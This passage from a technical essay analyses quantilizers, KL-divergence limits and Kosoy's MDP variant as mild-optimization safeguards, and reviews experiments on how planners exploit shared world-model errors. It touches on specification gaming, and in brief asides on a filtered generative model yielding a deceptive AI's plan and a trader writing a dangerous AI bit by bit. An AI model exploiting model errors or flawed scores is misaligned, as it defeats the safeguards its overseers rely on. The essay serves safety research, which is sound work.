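In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor treats the hidden cost as the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value. If this overestimate averages at most k under the base distribution, a quantilizer for some q gives the best guaranteed true value. If no choice guarantees a positive value, doing nothing is best.

In the warehouse, errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 orders. If underestimates count as zero, the average overestimate under the base distribution is 0.4 × 20, or 8 orders. At q = 0.1, the guarantee allows an average overestimate ten times as large, or 80 orders. The actual average is at most about 35 orders, when all plans are equally good. The guarantee is looser because it must also cover errors concentrated on a few plans, such as the bug that adds 500 orders to one plan in a thousand.

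Underestimates have to count as zero because they could otherwise cancel out large overestimates in the average. Suppose the simulator overestimates one plan in a hundred by a million orders and underestimates another by a million. The average error is zero, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always pick the overestimated plan. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if only the average error is known and errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, copying the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

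Carey also extends Taylor's bound to a model that never underestimates an action's value by more than c. If the average error under the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most k/q + c(1/q − 1). With k = 0, c = 40 orders and q = 0.1, the bound is 360 orders, which is far too loose to be useful in the warehouse.

### Harm that adds up

For a sequence of separate games, Taylor assumes that value and hidden cost both add up across games. The total cost of a sequence of actions is then c₁(a₁) + c₂(a₂) + … + c_T(a_T), and no action changes a later game. The expected cost of each game is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Expected values add, so the same bound holds for the total. For example, if the base distribution would produce an expected 0.1 harmful actions over 100 decisions, the expected number at q = 0.1 is at most 1.

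This bound holds however the harms on different days are correlated, whether the simulator overlooks the same harm every day or a different one each day. The random draw also prevents a shared error from causing an accident every day, as it would for a program that always takes the top-ranked action. If the simulator ranks the harmful action first all season, the quantilizer has only a 1 percent chance of taking it each day and a 37 percent chance of never taking it in 100 days.

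### Harm from combinations

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose warehouse managers skip the battery check on one day in ten, at random. A single skipped check is harmless, but ten in a row start a fire. Under this base distribution, the chance of skipping the next ten checks is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the simulator always ranks plans without a check highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 skips every check. This makes ten skips in a row 10¹⁰ times more likely, even though no single choice became more than ten times more likely.

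Error correlation matters a great deal here, unlike in the additive case. If the simulator's error is independent each morning and makes skipping look better on one morning in ten, the quantilizer skips one check in ten, and ten skips in a row remain as unlikely as before. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that the error makes skipping look better all season, there is a 10 percent chance of a fire.

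Taylor illustrates the danger with a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the base distribution is a coin toss, no choice can become more than twice as likely, so under the additive assumption the trader's expected harm is at most twice the coin's. But a trader free to choose every bit could write any program of that length, including a dangerous AI. Independent errors each minute would almost certainly produce a meaningless file, so writing a dangerous AI requires something that steers the choices consistently over the whole million minutes.

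The same problem occurs in a milder form whenever the harm grows faster than the number of harmful actions. Suppose the warehouse can survive one accident but not two. The chance of at least two accidents in 100 days is 0.46 percent at the base probability of 0.001 a day. At the quantilizer's probability of 0.01 a day, it is 26 percent, or 57 times as high.

Earlier decisions can also change the situations that later ones face. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary plans leave the aisles congested overnight, and 10 percent of people's actions in congested aisles cause an accident. Under the base distribution, the chance of an accident by this route is 0.001. If the simulator overrates both mistakes, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 leaves the aisles congested 10 percent of the time and then always causes an accident, so the two linked decisions raise the chance to 0.1, a hundredfold increase.

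Quantilizing complete season plans avoids all of this because it multiplies the probability of any sequence by at most 1/q, so the bound covers combinations too. But like other methods that select whole plans, it gives up most of the gain. If predicted values vary independently from day to day, a quantilizer that chooses one plan for 100 days needs a q of about 10⁻⁶⁸ to match the predicted gain from choosing in the top tenth every day. A q that small gives no real protection.

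### Kosoy's version for linked decisions

Vanessa Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for finite Markov decision processes that lies between these two extremes. It assumes that each state the system passes through carries an unknown penalty and that these penalties add up. People's usual policy, called the reference policy, is known to incur a limited average penalty.

Let Z(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later days counting for less. If P(s) is the penalty in state s, then

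average penalty = Σ Z(s)P(s) ≤ [largest ratio Z(s)/Z_ref(s)] × Σ Z_ref(s)P(s)

where Z_ref is the share of time under the reference policy. The bound is tight, because the whole penalty could be on the state with the largest ratio. Kosoy therefore looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − η × largest ratio Z(s)/Z_ref(s)

where η is the highest average penalty that the reference policy might incur.

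Suppose the warehouse is congested 1 percent of the time under the people's policy and would be congested 30 percent of the time under a new policy, and this ratio of 30 is the highest for any state. If η is 1 order a day, the new policy's hidden penalty could be as high as 30 orders a day, compared with 1 for the people's policy. The method therefore counts the new policy as better only if it gains more than 29 orders a day over the people's policy. The method rules out any policy that enters a state people never reach, because the ratio for that state is infinite.

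This handles the two linked mistakes above because it counts both how often a policy causes congestion and what the policy does afterwards. It also handles the battery checks if the state description includes the number of checks skipped in a row, since people almost never reach a state with ten skipped checks. If the description records only today's check, the ratio for skipping every day is only 10.

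Kosoy proves that a computer can find an exact solution in time polynomial in the size of the decision process. With the usual discounting, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random. Limiting departures from the reference policy is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the number of states can be enormous. Ten thousand pallets, each in one of two places, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

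A more serious limitation for a world model is that the method assumes the transition probabilities are correct and allows errors only in the rewards. If the simulator predicts that the new policy will cause congestion 2 percent of the time, but the real figure is 30 percent, the program calculates a ratio of 2 instead of 30.

### Limits on KL divergence

Many systems instead limit KL divergence, which measures how far behaviour departs from the base distribution. For example, developers who train language models on human ratings often penalize divergence from the original model. The divergence of a distribution P from D is the average, under P, of ln(P(a)/D(a)). For a quantilizer with no tie at the cutoff, it is ln(1/q), or about 2.3 at q = 0.1. The divergences of separate decisions add, so 100 such decisions have a total divergence of about 230.

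How much overestimation does a budget of K for the whole season allow? Let X be the total error of a season plan, and suppose that under the base distribution it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation S. For any positive number λ, one can reweight the base distribution in proportion to exp(λX). The divergence of P from this reweighted distribution can't be negative, and writing it out gives

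K ≥ λ × (average of X under P) − ln(average of exp(λX) under D)

For a normal distribution the last term is λ²S²/2, so the average overestimate is at most K/λ + λS²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2K)/S, where it equals

S√(2K)

A policy can reach this limit by shifting the whole distribution of X upward by S√(2K), which has a divergence of exactly K.

As in whole-plan selection, S grows as √T if the errors on different days are independent and as T if they are fully shared. The limits below are for 100 days, a daily standard deviation of 1 and a season budget of K = 2.

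| Correlation between errors on different days of a season plan | Spread S of the total error | Largest average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.75 | 87 | 173 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 |

The same budget can therefore permit ten times as much overestimation when the errors are shared. But the correlation in this table also depends on how managers normally choose plans. Suppose there are ten kinds of plan, each with its own recurring error. If managers normally pick one kind and keep it all season, the errors within a season plan are fully shared, and always picking the most overrated kind has a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3. If managers normally pick a kind at random every morning, the errors largely average out within a season plan, and using the same overrated kind for 100 days has a divergence of 230. A budget of 2 rules that out, even though the simulator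 makes the same mistakes in both cases.

The limit set by a separate daily budget doesn't depend on correlation in this way. If the decisions are separate and the base distribution is the same every day, a daily budget of 2 allows an overestimate of up to 2 each day and 200 over the season, whether errors are fresh or recurring. A daily budget of 0.02 allows at most 20 over the season.

A KL budget gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. It limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the base probabilities, so a policy can make one action far more likely if the rest of its behaviour stays close to normal. With a budget of K = 2, an action with a base probability of 0.001 can reach a probability of 39 percent. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.135 and takes that action at most 0.74 percent of the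 time.

The normal formula can also be badly wrong for such errors. The simulator bug that adds 500 orders to one plan in a thousand gives errors a standard deviation of about 16 orders, so the formula's limit on the overestimate at K = 2 is 32 orders. But a policy within this budget can choose the affected plans 39 percent of the time and be overrated by 193 orders on average.

### Where the base distribution comes from

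All these limits require a base distribution that people can trust, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write one down. The post suggests training a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, on records of human actions. People could then ask the model for what a good person would do, but it might imitate somebody who wrongly believes they are good. Harder filtering makes unusual outputs more likely, which could include the plan of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant scientist.

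The records may also leave out why people's actions were safe. Suppose managers use the narrow aisles on one day in five, but only when few robots are out. A model trained on records that omit the number of robots would assign this choice a probability of 0.2 on busy days too, when no manager would make it. Even imitating that model exactly would be dangerous.

Ordinary records also contain little evidence about rare harm. If days are independent, n days without an accident give 95 percent confidence that the daily risk is below about 3/n. Over 100 decisions at q = 0.1, the expected number of accidents is then at most 3,000/n. To get this below 0.01, the warehouse would need 300,000 accident-free days, roughly the record of 300 warehouses over four years.

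### What mildness costs in performance

Suppose the true values of warehouse plans also have a standard deviation of 20 orders, so predictions have a standard deviation of 28. The table compares a quantilizer's gain over a typical plan with the gain it can guarantee, which is the predicted gain minus the worst possible overestimate, 8/q.

| q | Predicted gain | Real gain if errors are normal | Guaranteed gain |
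|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 25 | −30 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 38 | −722 |

A manager who trusted only the guarantee would choose a q of about 0.4 and gain 14 orders a day instead of the 25 available at q = 0.1. Better information makes stronger optimization acceptable, as *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* also finds for a related rule. If the manager knew that the average overestimate under the base distribution was at most 1 order, the best guarantee would be at a q of about 0.08.

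Another drawback of quantilizers, according to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is that sampling about 1/q actions to find a good one takes a lot of computing time for little gain in selection. A hundred samples provide 6.6 bits of selection and a thousand provide only 10, so a larger generative model might be a better use of the same computing time. One reply in the post's discussion is that a second model could learn to imitate the filtered outputs directly. Another is that quantilizers only need to be safer than maximizers, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering.

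Carey tested this kind of imitation in three computer games, each with a flawed score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel far without falling. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human games. They did better on the real aim than reinforcement learning on the flawed score in all three games, but only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01, did a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. (The top hundredth of its 380 recorded games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.)

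These experiments involve small systems and concern errors in the score, not in a world model. How to train a quantilizer in general is still an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

### Shared errors inside the base distribution

A quantilizer avoids strange actions, but the model may also be wrong about ordinary ones. Suppose 20 percent of managers' plans use the narrow aisles, and each of these plans causes a loss of 30 orders a day that the simulator doesn't predict. The average hidden loss under the base distribution is then 6 orders a day. If these plans rank highest, any quantilizer with q of 0.2 or less chooses them every day and loses 30 orders each time. The guarantee still holds, since at q = 0.2 it allows a loss of up to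 five times the average, but people may have accepted the narrow aisles only because managers used them occasionally.

If the harm adds up, one can calculate which values of q are acceptable. Let h be the average harm per decision under the base distribution and H the most harm that is acceptable over T decisions. The guarantee keeps the expected total within H if

q ≥ T × h/H

With an accident risk of 0.001 per decision and a limit of 0.5 expected accidents over the whole run, 100 decisions require a q of at least 0.2. At 500 decisions q must be 1, which means copying people exactly. Beyond 500 decisions, even exact copying exceeds the limit. A longer run stays within the limit only if someone lowers the risk in the base distribution, for instance by finding and removing the harmful action.

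If the harm comes from using the same action too often, the limit has to be on its frequency. Suppose that when robots use the narrow aisles on more than 40 percent of days, the floor there wears out faster than the staff can repair it. People use these aisles 20 percent of the time, so a q of 0.5 keeps the expected share at or below 40 percent. Someone who didn't know about the wear would have no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.1, and at 0.1 a shared error in favour of the narrow aisles could send robots through them every day.

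## What have experiments with learned world models found?

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case of a policy that repeatedly used the same model error. In the game it studied, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the player's score is the number of time steps it survives. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network on recordings of the game to predict what happens next, then trained a policy entirely inside the network's predictions. The policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and certain movements made fireballs vanish as they started to form. These movements did not work in the real game.

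How well the trick worked depended on how random the learned game was. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to several possible next moments and draws one. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Values below 1 favour the most likely outcome, and values above 1 make unlikely outcomes more likely.

| Temperature during training | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
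|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random scores about 210 in the real game, so the policies from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful.

Randomness helped in two ways. First, it brings the fireballs back. At most moments no monster starts to fire, so firing is rarely the most likely outcome. If the network gives firing a probability of 10 percent, a temperature of 0.1 cuts this to about 1 in 3.5 billion, while a temperature of 1.15 raises it to 13 percent. Second, randomness makes any remaining trick unreliable, because the same movement no longer always has the same effect, so a policy that really dodges scores better on average. Too much randomness makes the game so hard that the policy learns less, which may be why the real score drops again at 1.30.

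The flaw recurred because the network stayed the same, but the experiment doesn't show how much the recurrence mattered, because raising the temperature made the flaw harder to reuse and also made the whole simulated game harder. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy even scored lower in the model than in the real game.

### Missed plans and misjudged plans

More recent experiments compare the predicted and real outcomes of many candidate plans. Jia and colleagues, who found that averaging demonstrations can beat choosing among them, also asked why planners fail. Their planners search much as PETS does, sampling a few hundred sequences of movements and then sampling new ones close to the best. They rank the sequences by the squared distance between the predicted outcome and the goal image, with the smallest distance ranked best.

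A planner can fail because it never tries a good plan (a search failure) or because the model ranks a bad plan above a good one (a scoring failure). Each test task came with a known solution, so Jia and colleagues could tell these apart by scoring the solution with the planner's own cost function. They had found a search failure if the solution had a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, and a scoring failure otherwise.

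| Simulated environment | Search failures with the model DINO-WM | Search failures with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a block to a target) | 29 of 34 failures | 23 of 28 |
| Wall (reach a goal through a door) | 19 of 25 | not tested |
| Metaworld (robot-arm tasks) | 0 of 67 | 0 of 85 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

In Metaworld and RoboCasa, every failure was a scoring failure, though the cost formula was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to actual images from the Metaworld simulator, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one 94 percent of the time. On the model's predicted images, this fell to 54 percent, which is about chance. Among plans for the same task, the figure was 98 percent on the simulator's images and 25 percent on the predicted ones. The 25 percent figure is below chance because the comparison includes the planner's own choices,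 which have low predicted costs and often fail.

These data show the optimizer's curse. The nearest demonstration, which was chosen without the model, typically turned out better than predicted, by 0.23 units of cost. The best-looking of 100 demonstrations turned out better by 0.14, but the best-looking plan from the planner's own search turned out worse than predicted, by 0.29.

Jia and colleagues kept PushT fixed and degraded only the model, by storing its parameters less precisely, to check that the environments alone didn't explain the difference. With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 22 percent of all failures at full precision to 80 percent at 6 bits and 100 percent at 3 bits. Distance to the goal also mattered. When the goal was twice as far away, about half of DINO-WM's failures on PushT were scoring failures.

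### The effect of a larger search

A larger search should help if the planner has missed a good plan, but it may only find larger errors if the model misjudges plans. Jia and colleagues tested this by quadrupling the number of candidate plans. In Metaworld, the predicted cost of the chosen plan fell on 108 of 112 tasks with each of the two models, but the real cost fell on only 48 and 53. The size of the predicted improvement was almost uncorrelated with the size of the real one (rank correlations of −0.10 and −0.02). In PushT, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24.

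The number of solved tasks gives weaker evidence. In PushT it rose from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with the second model, JEPA-WM. In Metaworld it fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM but rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, which could be chance. The difference between the two environments is statistically clear only for DINO-WM.

Enlarging a search also changes where it takes place, so to better isolate the effect of size, Jia and colleagues had the model choose among random subsets of the same 30 demonstrations. As a subset grew from one demonstration to 30, the chance that it contained a successful one rose from 45 to 95 percent. The model's success rate peaked at about 55 percent with 5 to 12 demonstrations, then fell to 50 or 52 percent. Adding demonstrations raised the success rate where the model ranked them well and lowered it where the model ranked them badly.

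The average of these demonstrations solved 127 of 168 tasks, while having a model choose among them solved at most 87. Choosing with the same cost formula applied to real outcomes would have solved 134 or 135, so good demonstrations were available, but prediction error kept the model from choosing them. Averaging doesn't always work, though. Jia and colleagues selected the demonstrations partly by where the robot's hand should end up, and without that information the average solved only 13 tasks. In Wall, the average solved 3 of 64 tasks because the demonstrations go through the door at different times. A planner that started its search from demonstrations solved 59.

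### How much error the candidates share

For the Metaworld demonstrations, Jia and colleagues estimate that about half of the squared error was common to all candidates for a task. This half adds the same amount to every candidate's cost, so it cancels when the planner compares them. The other half varied between candidates, and its spread was typically 0.86 times that of the real differences between them.

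This allows a rough check of the normal theory. If the errors were independent of the true costs, their share of any apparent improvement would be 0.86²/(0.86² + 1), or 43 percent. In the experiment with growing subsets, the predicted cost of DINO-WM's choice fell by 0.27 while its real cost fell by only 0.14, so 48 percent of the apparent improvement was false. The two percentages are closer than one might expect, because Jia and colleagues warn that real errors are neither zero-mean nor independent of the action. In RoboCasa, for example, errors grew with the distance between a plan and the nearest demonstration. An optimizer that can choose plans far from the demonstrations can therefore find larger errors than one would expect from the average over demonstrations.

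The shared half measures the correlation *r* between candidates in one decision. It doesn't show whether the same kind of action will be overrated in the next decision, which depends on ρ. The Metaworld failures give weak evidence about this. DINO-WM's best-looking plan failed on 14 of 16 tasks in each of four families, such as opening a door or closing a drawer, but on only 2 of 16 pushing tasks and 1 of 16 button-pressing tasks. In a seventh family, it failed on 9 of 16. Across all seven families, the correlation between failures on two tasks in the same family is about 0.5. The model had overrated the plan in every failure. However, some families may simply be harder than others, and a correlation between failures isn't the same as a correlation between errors.

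### Why the larger error may do less harm

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured the common and action-specific parts directly. They tested four families of world models on four tasks, with 256 starting positions per task. From each position they ran the same 300 action sequences in the simulator and in the model. The average error over the 300 is the common part, and whatever remains for each sequence is specific to that action. The two parts add up exactly:

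average squared error = (size of the common error)² + average of (size of the action-specific error)²

They then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But in 6 of those 14, correcting only the smaller, action-specific part gave a better ranking of the plans and a better top 30 than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. Correcting the common part was not reliably better on either measure in any of the 16 combinations.

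For example, a robot might need to stop 10 metres down an aisle. Plan A would actually take it to 8 metres and plan B to 13, so A is better. Its squared distance from the target is 4, compared with 9 for B.

| Error added to both predictions | Squared distance for A | Squared distance for B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | A |
| 5 metres sideways | 29 | 34 | A |
| 2 metres short | 16 | 1 | B |

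The sideways error is larger, but it adds 25 to both scores, so the choice stays the same. The smaller error lies along the line between the two plans and reverses their ranking. Both errors shift the two predicted positions equally, but only the sideways error shifts the two scores equally. In general, a shared error b changes the gap between two squared distances by twice the inner product of b with the difference between the two predicted outcomes, so its direction matters as well as its size.

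Sometimes the common part matters more. In a separate test with the model LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues executed the average of the selected action sequences, and repairing the common part worked better on two tasks. On a cube-moving task, neither repair clearly improved both measures. The distance to the goal image hardly agreed with physical success on that task, even when they used the real outcome to compute it.

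The relative size of the two parts also depends on the candidates. The 300 sequences came from the last round of a search, when candidates tend to resemble each other. When Min and colleagues compared four actions that varied more from each start, the action-specific part was larger in 15 of 16 combinations. A single figure for the share of common error therefore doesn't describe a model unless the candidates are also specified.

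Ordinary training can leave action-specific error in place. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between actions, as a fraction of the real differences, and let c be the cosine between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. The squared error in the differences, relative to their real size, is

1 + g² − 2gc

If c is 0.3, predicting differences of the right size gives an error of 1.4, while shrinking them to 0.3 of their size gives 0.91. Training therefore favors models that understate how much actions matter. On long PushT predictions, further training with squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 without clearly improving the direction of the predicted differences. Min and colleagues tried several other training objectives in 72 runs. Some reduced action-specific error, but none clearly improved the planner's success in the environment.

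Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, had more success with a related method. They took a recorded action and its real outcome, then searched for a slightly different action that the model scored as a better way to reach that outcome. When executed, the actions they found ended farther from that outcome. Training the model to stop scoring these actions above the recorded ones raised planning success in every environment. Success rose from 82 to 96 percent in a strict version of a two-room navigation task, but by only 3 percentage points on PushT.

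Both studies measure errors that differ between actions from the same starting position. Neither tracks whether an error returns in a later decision.

### Which errors return in later episodes

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, come closest to measuring recurrence. They studied models that keep learning during use by comparing each prediction with the actual outcome of the action just taken. At every decision in a block-pushing task, they also reset the simulator and tried nine different actions from the same position. This let them separate the error common to all nine actions from the error specific to each, throughout each attempt at the task.

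The common part made up 43 to 79 percent of the squared error, depending on the shape of the block. AdaJEPA, an existing method, updates the model after every action and restores the original at the end of the episode. On a shape the model hadn't seen in training, it cut the common part to 46 percent of its original squared size but the action-specific part only to 93 percent. Niu and colleagues then took only the common shift from a nearly equivalent version of AdaJEPA, added it to the original model's predictions, and recovered 91 percent of the gain in success.

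This result is compatible with Min and colleagues' findings because the two studies address different questions. A common error in the predicted position displaces the planner's goal, as with the robot that stops short, so it can be worth correcting. AdaJEPA receives the result of only one action in each position, which reveals little about how the error varies between actions. It got 91 percent of its gain from the common part, which shows what such a method can correct but not which correction would be most valuable.

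They next tested whether a correction learned in one episode was still useful in the next.

| Model used for planning | Success with a familiar shape | Success with a new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| Common shift measured in the current episode | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Common shift carried over from the previous episode | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Model trained on 100 earlier episodes | 76.0% | 55.3% |
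| The same, plus quick updates erased after each episode | 86.7% | 77.3% |

The carried-over shift was worse than no correction, while training on many earlier episodes helped a great deal. This is because errors recur in similar situations, and two successive episodes rarely visit the same ones. Niu and colleagues measured the cosine between the directions of the common errors in pairs of situations. It was 0.87 to 0.89 for two successive decisions in an episode, 0.57 to 0.71 for similar situations in different episodes, and 0.06 to 0.12 for dissimilar ones.

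So the same model's errors can be almost fully shared between some decisions and almost independent between others. The average ρ for a whole run would therefore rise if the system kept returning to the same situations.

The results also give a lower limit on how much of the error recurs. For the new shape, training on 100 earlier episodes reduced the squared common error in later episodes by 58 percent, so at least that much must have been predictable from earlier experience. The action-specific error fell by 18 percent after 100 episodes but by only 1 percent after 10. The remaining action-specific error may be independent, or may recur in ways that 100 episodes were too few to reveal. Niu and colleagues measured recurrence across decisions but didn't vary it.

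### How small an error can reverse a ranking

Experiments can show how often a model misranks plans in a few environments, and formal results can add to this by showing when misranking is possible at all. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which defines the reversed pairs of policies discussed earlier, gives a geometric reason why they are so hard to avoid. Suppose a policy has two adjustable settings. In reality, raising the first by one unit is worth 3 orders and raising the second by one unit is worth 1, but the model swaps these two values. The model then predicts a gain of 5 orders from lowering the first setting by one unit and raising the second by two, but the real result is a loss of 1.

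The paper proves that an open set of policies contains a reversed pair whenever such a direction exists at some point in the set. If the real and predicted gradients instead point the same way wherever both are nonzero, the model ranks all the policies in the set correctly (leaving aside models or worlds in which every policy has the same value). With many settings, an imperfect model will hardly ever meet that condition, and the paper concludes that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

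Limiting the planner to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. Under mild conditions, a reward function always has an imperfect substitute that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies on a finite list. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions don't guarantee such a substitute for a world model. It also proves that a wrong reward function in the true world could produce any reversal that a wrong world model causes, but the converse is false.

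Because exact agreement is so rare, the paper also defines a weaker standard that tolerates small reversals, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a horizon within which a model meets it. The bound loosens as the horizon grows. If it limits the error in any policy's value to B, then when the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the real loss from choosing the worse one and the gain the model predicted add up to at most 2B. For a model with exact rewards that misplaces at most half a percent of the probability at each step, 2B is 0.86 out of a possible 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 66 out of a possible 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

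Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small error in a model's transition probabilities can reverse its ranking of two actions. Suppose one packing method succeeds 50.1 percent of the time and another 50 percent, but the model estimates 49.9 percent for the first and 50 percent for the second. An error of 0.2 percentage points then leads the model to pick the wrong method. An even smaller error can reverse the ranking if the gap between the two methods is also smaller.

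They also prove that a model can be completely wrong about what happens next and still be exactly right about the value of every policy. A simulator that always puts a pallet in the left bay when it actually goes to the right one does no harm if the two bays are equally useful. So the accuracy of a model's predictions doesn't show whether a particular choice is safe. A reversed ranking may also do little harm. In the packing example, the wrong choice loses only one success in a thousand decisions. To judge a choice, one has to compare the model's error with how much better the right option is.

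These theorems concern a fixed model, and a fixed model that ranks two policies wrongly will make the same error every time someone uses it. They don't measure either kind of sharing.

### Certifying many decisions with one audit

Zhu and colleagues also divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts. The first is what the agent would have lost even with a perfect world model, because its way of choosing is flawed. The second is the change in loss from using the imperfect model, which can be negative if the model's mistakes happen to help.

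One proof shows that watching the agent act may never reveal how much of a loss comes from the planner and how much from the simulator, because the missing information can lie entirely in actions the agent never takes. Suppose a warehouse loses 50 orders a day compared with the best possible plan. In some cases, its records fit equally well with the planner causing all of the loss, the simulator causing all of it, or anything in between. Any estimate of the planner's share must then be off by at least 25 orders a day on average in the worst case, however long the records are. Finding out more requires trying the actions the agent has not taken.

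They therefore propose certifying individual choices. Suppose the model predicts that a new policy is better than the present one. If E₁ and E₀ limit the model's error for the new and the present policy, then

real advantage ≥ predicted advantage − E₁ − E₀

The agent switches only when the right-hand side is positive. A version for repeated planning applies the same test in each state and keeps the current policy wherever the test fails. If the error bounds are valid, the resulting policy is never worse on average than the current one.

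One theorem bears directly on using a model many times. An audit tries every action in every state n times in the real world. With D states, m combinations of state and action, and an allowed failure probability α, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by at most

√[(D ln 2 + ln(4m/α))/(2n)]

everywhere at once, with probability at least 1 − α. Because this covers all states and actions together, the agent can reuse the audit for any number of later comparisons, even if it chooses them after seeing the results. Adaptive search therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

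The audit can require a very large number of trials. In an example with 100 states, 1,000 combinations, ten steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and α = 0.05, the agent can accept only predicted advantages above 5.7 out of a possible 10 after 10,000 trials of each combination. To accept advantages just above 1, it needs about 326,000 trials of each combination, or 326 million in all.

The audit's frequencies can also be misleading, with probability up to α, and then every later decision that relies on the audit may be wrong. The 5 percent is the chance that the audit is misleading at all, not an error rate per decision. The errors are shared, as with the simulator that causes either no accidents in a season or a hundred.

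In tests where language models had to call software tools, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on one benchmark 69 percent of the time without a world model, 22.5 percent when it always followed one, and 78 percent when it followed one only after Zhu and colleagues' verification check. Averaged over three benchmarks, the success rates were 63, 51 and 92 percent. Always following a world model can therefore be worse than having none, but these tests don't separate recurring errors from independent ones.

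### An experiment that would vary recurrence

None of these studies changes how strongly errors recur while keeping their size the same. A direct experiment could use an accurate simulator as the real world and add artificial errors to its predictions:

error = σ × (√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × F)

S is a random number fixed for each kind of action, and F is drawn anew at every decision. Both have mean zero and variance 1, so the error in any one prediction has the same distribution for every ρ. The experimenter would raise ρ from 0 to 1 and run the same four planners at each value: one that starts afresh every time, one that chooses whole plans, one that keeps a record of its best finds, and one that corrects itself from real outcomes. For each planner, the experimenter would record the total overestimate, the regret and the number of accidents.

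If the options are equally good and each decision starts from the same situation, the average overestimate should be the same at every ρ for the planner that starts afresh, but should vary with ρ for the other three. A second round could let each decision affect the situation in which the next one starts. The theory gives only bounds for most systems of that kind.

The experiment needs many independently drawn sets of errors, because at ρ = 1 a whole season provides only one. In the earlier example of 100 decisions with ten options each, estimating the mean total of 154σ with a standard error of 5 percent would take about 60 sets.

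A version with learned models could train 60 networks on different samples of the same data. The planner would use one network for the whole season in one condition and a randomly chosen network for each decision in the other. PETS also switches between networks, but only within its forecasts, and it uses all five networks for each real decision. Errors that all 60 networks share would recur in both conditions, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of recurrence.

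## How can the correlation be estimated from tests?

In an experiment with artificial errors, the experimenter chooses ρ, but for a world model in real use it has to be estimated by comparing predictions with real outcomes. Medical statisticians long ago solved much the same problem of estimating how consistently a rater or an instrument measures the same patients. Applying their method to a world model requires repeated trials of the same kinds of action in many different situations.

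### Variance components

The testers pick 20 kinds of plan and run each on 30 different mornings. Each time, they record the simulator's prediction before the run and the real result after it. For trial *j* of kind *i*, the model is

error = overall mean + s(i) + e(i, j)

where s(i) is the same in every trial of that kind and e(i, j) is new each time. Statisticians call this a variance-components model, because it splits the variance of the errors into a recurring part V_s and a fresh part V_e. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give the standard way to fit it, which uses two quantities:

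- The within-kind mean square is the variance of the errors around the average for their own kind. It estimates V_e.
- The between-kind mean square is the variance of the 20 averages, multiplied by the number of trials per kind, k. An average of k trials has variance V_s + V_e/k, so this estimates V_e + kV_s.

The recurring variance is therefore the difference between the two mean squares, divided by k. If k is 30, the between-kind mean square is 4.0, and the within-kind mean square is 1.0, then V_s = (4.0 − 1.0)/30 = 0.1, and ρ = 0.1/(0.1 + 1.0), or about 0.09. A recurring part this small is very hard to detect in any single trial, but by the formula for the effective number of decisions, it makes 1,000 decisions that use the same kind of plan count as about 11 independent ones.

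### Offsets and luck

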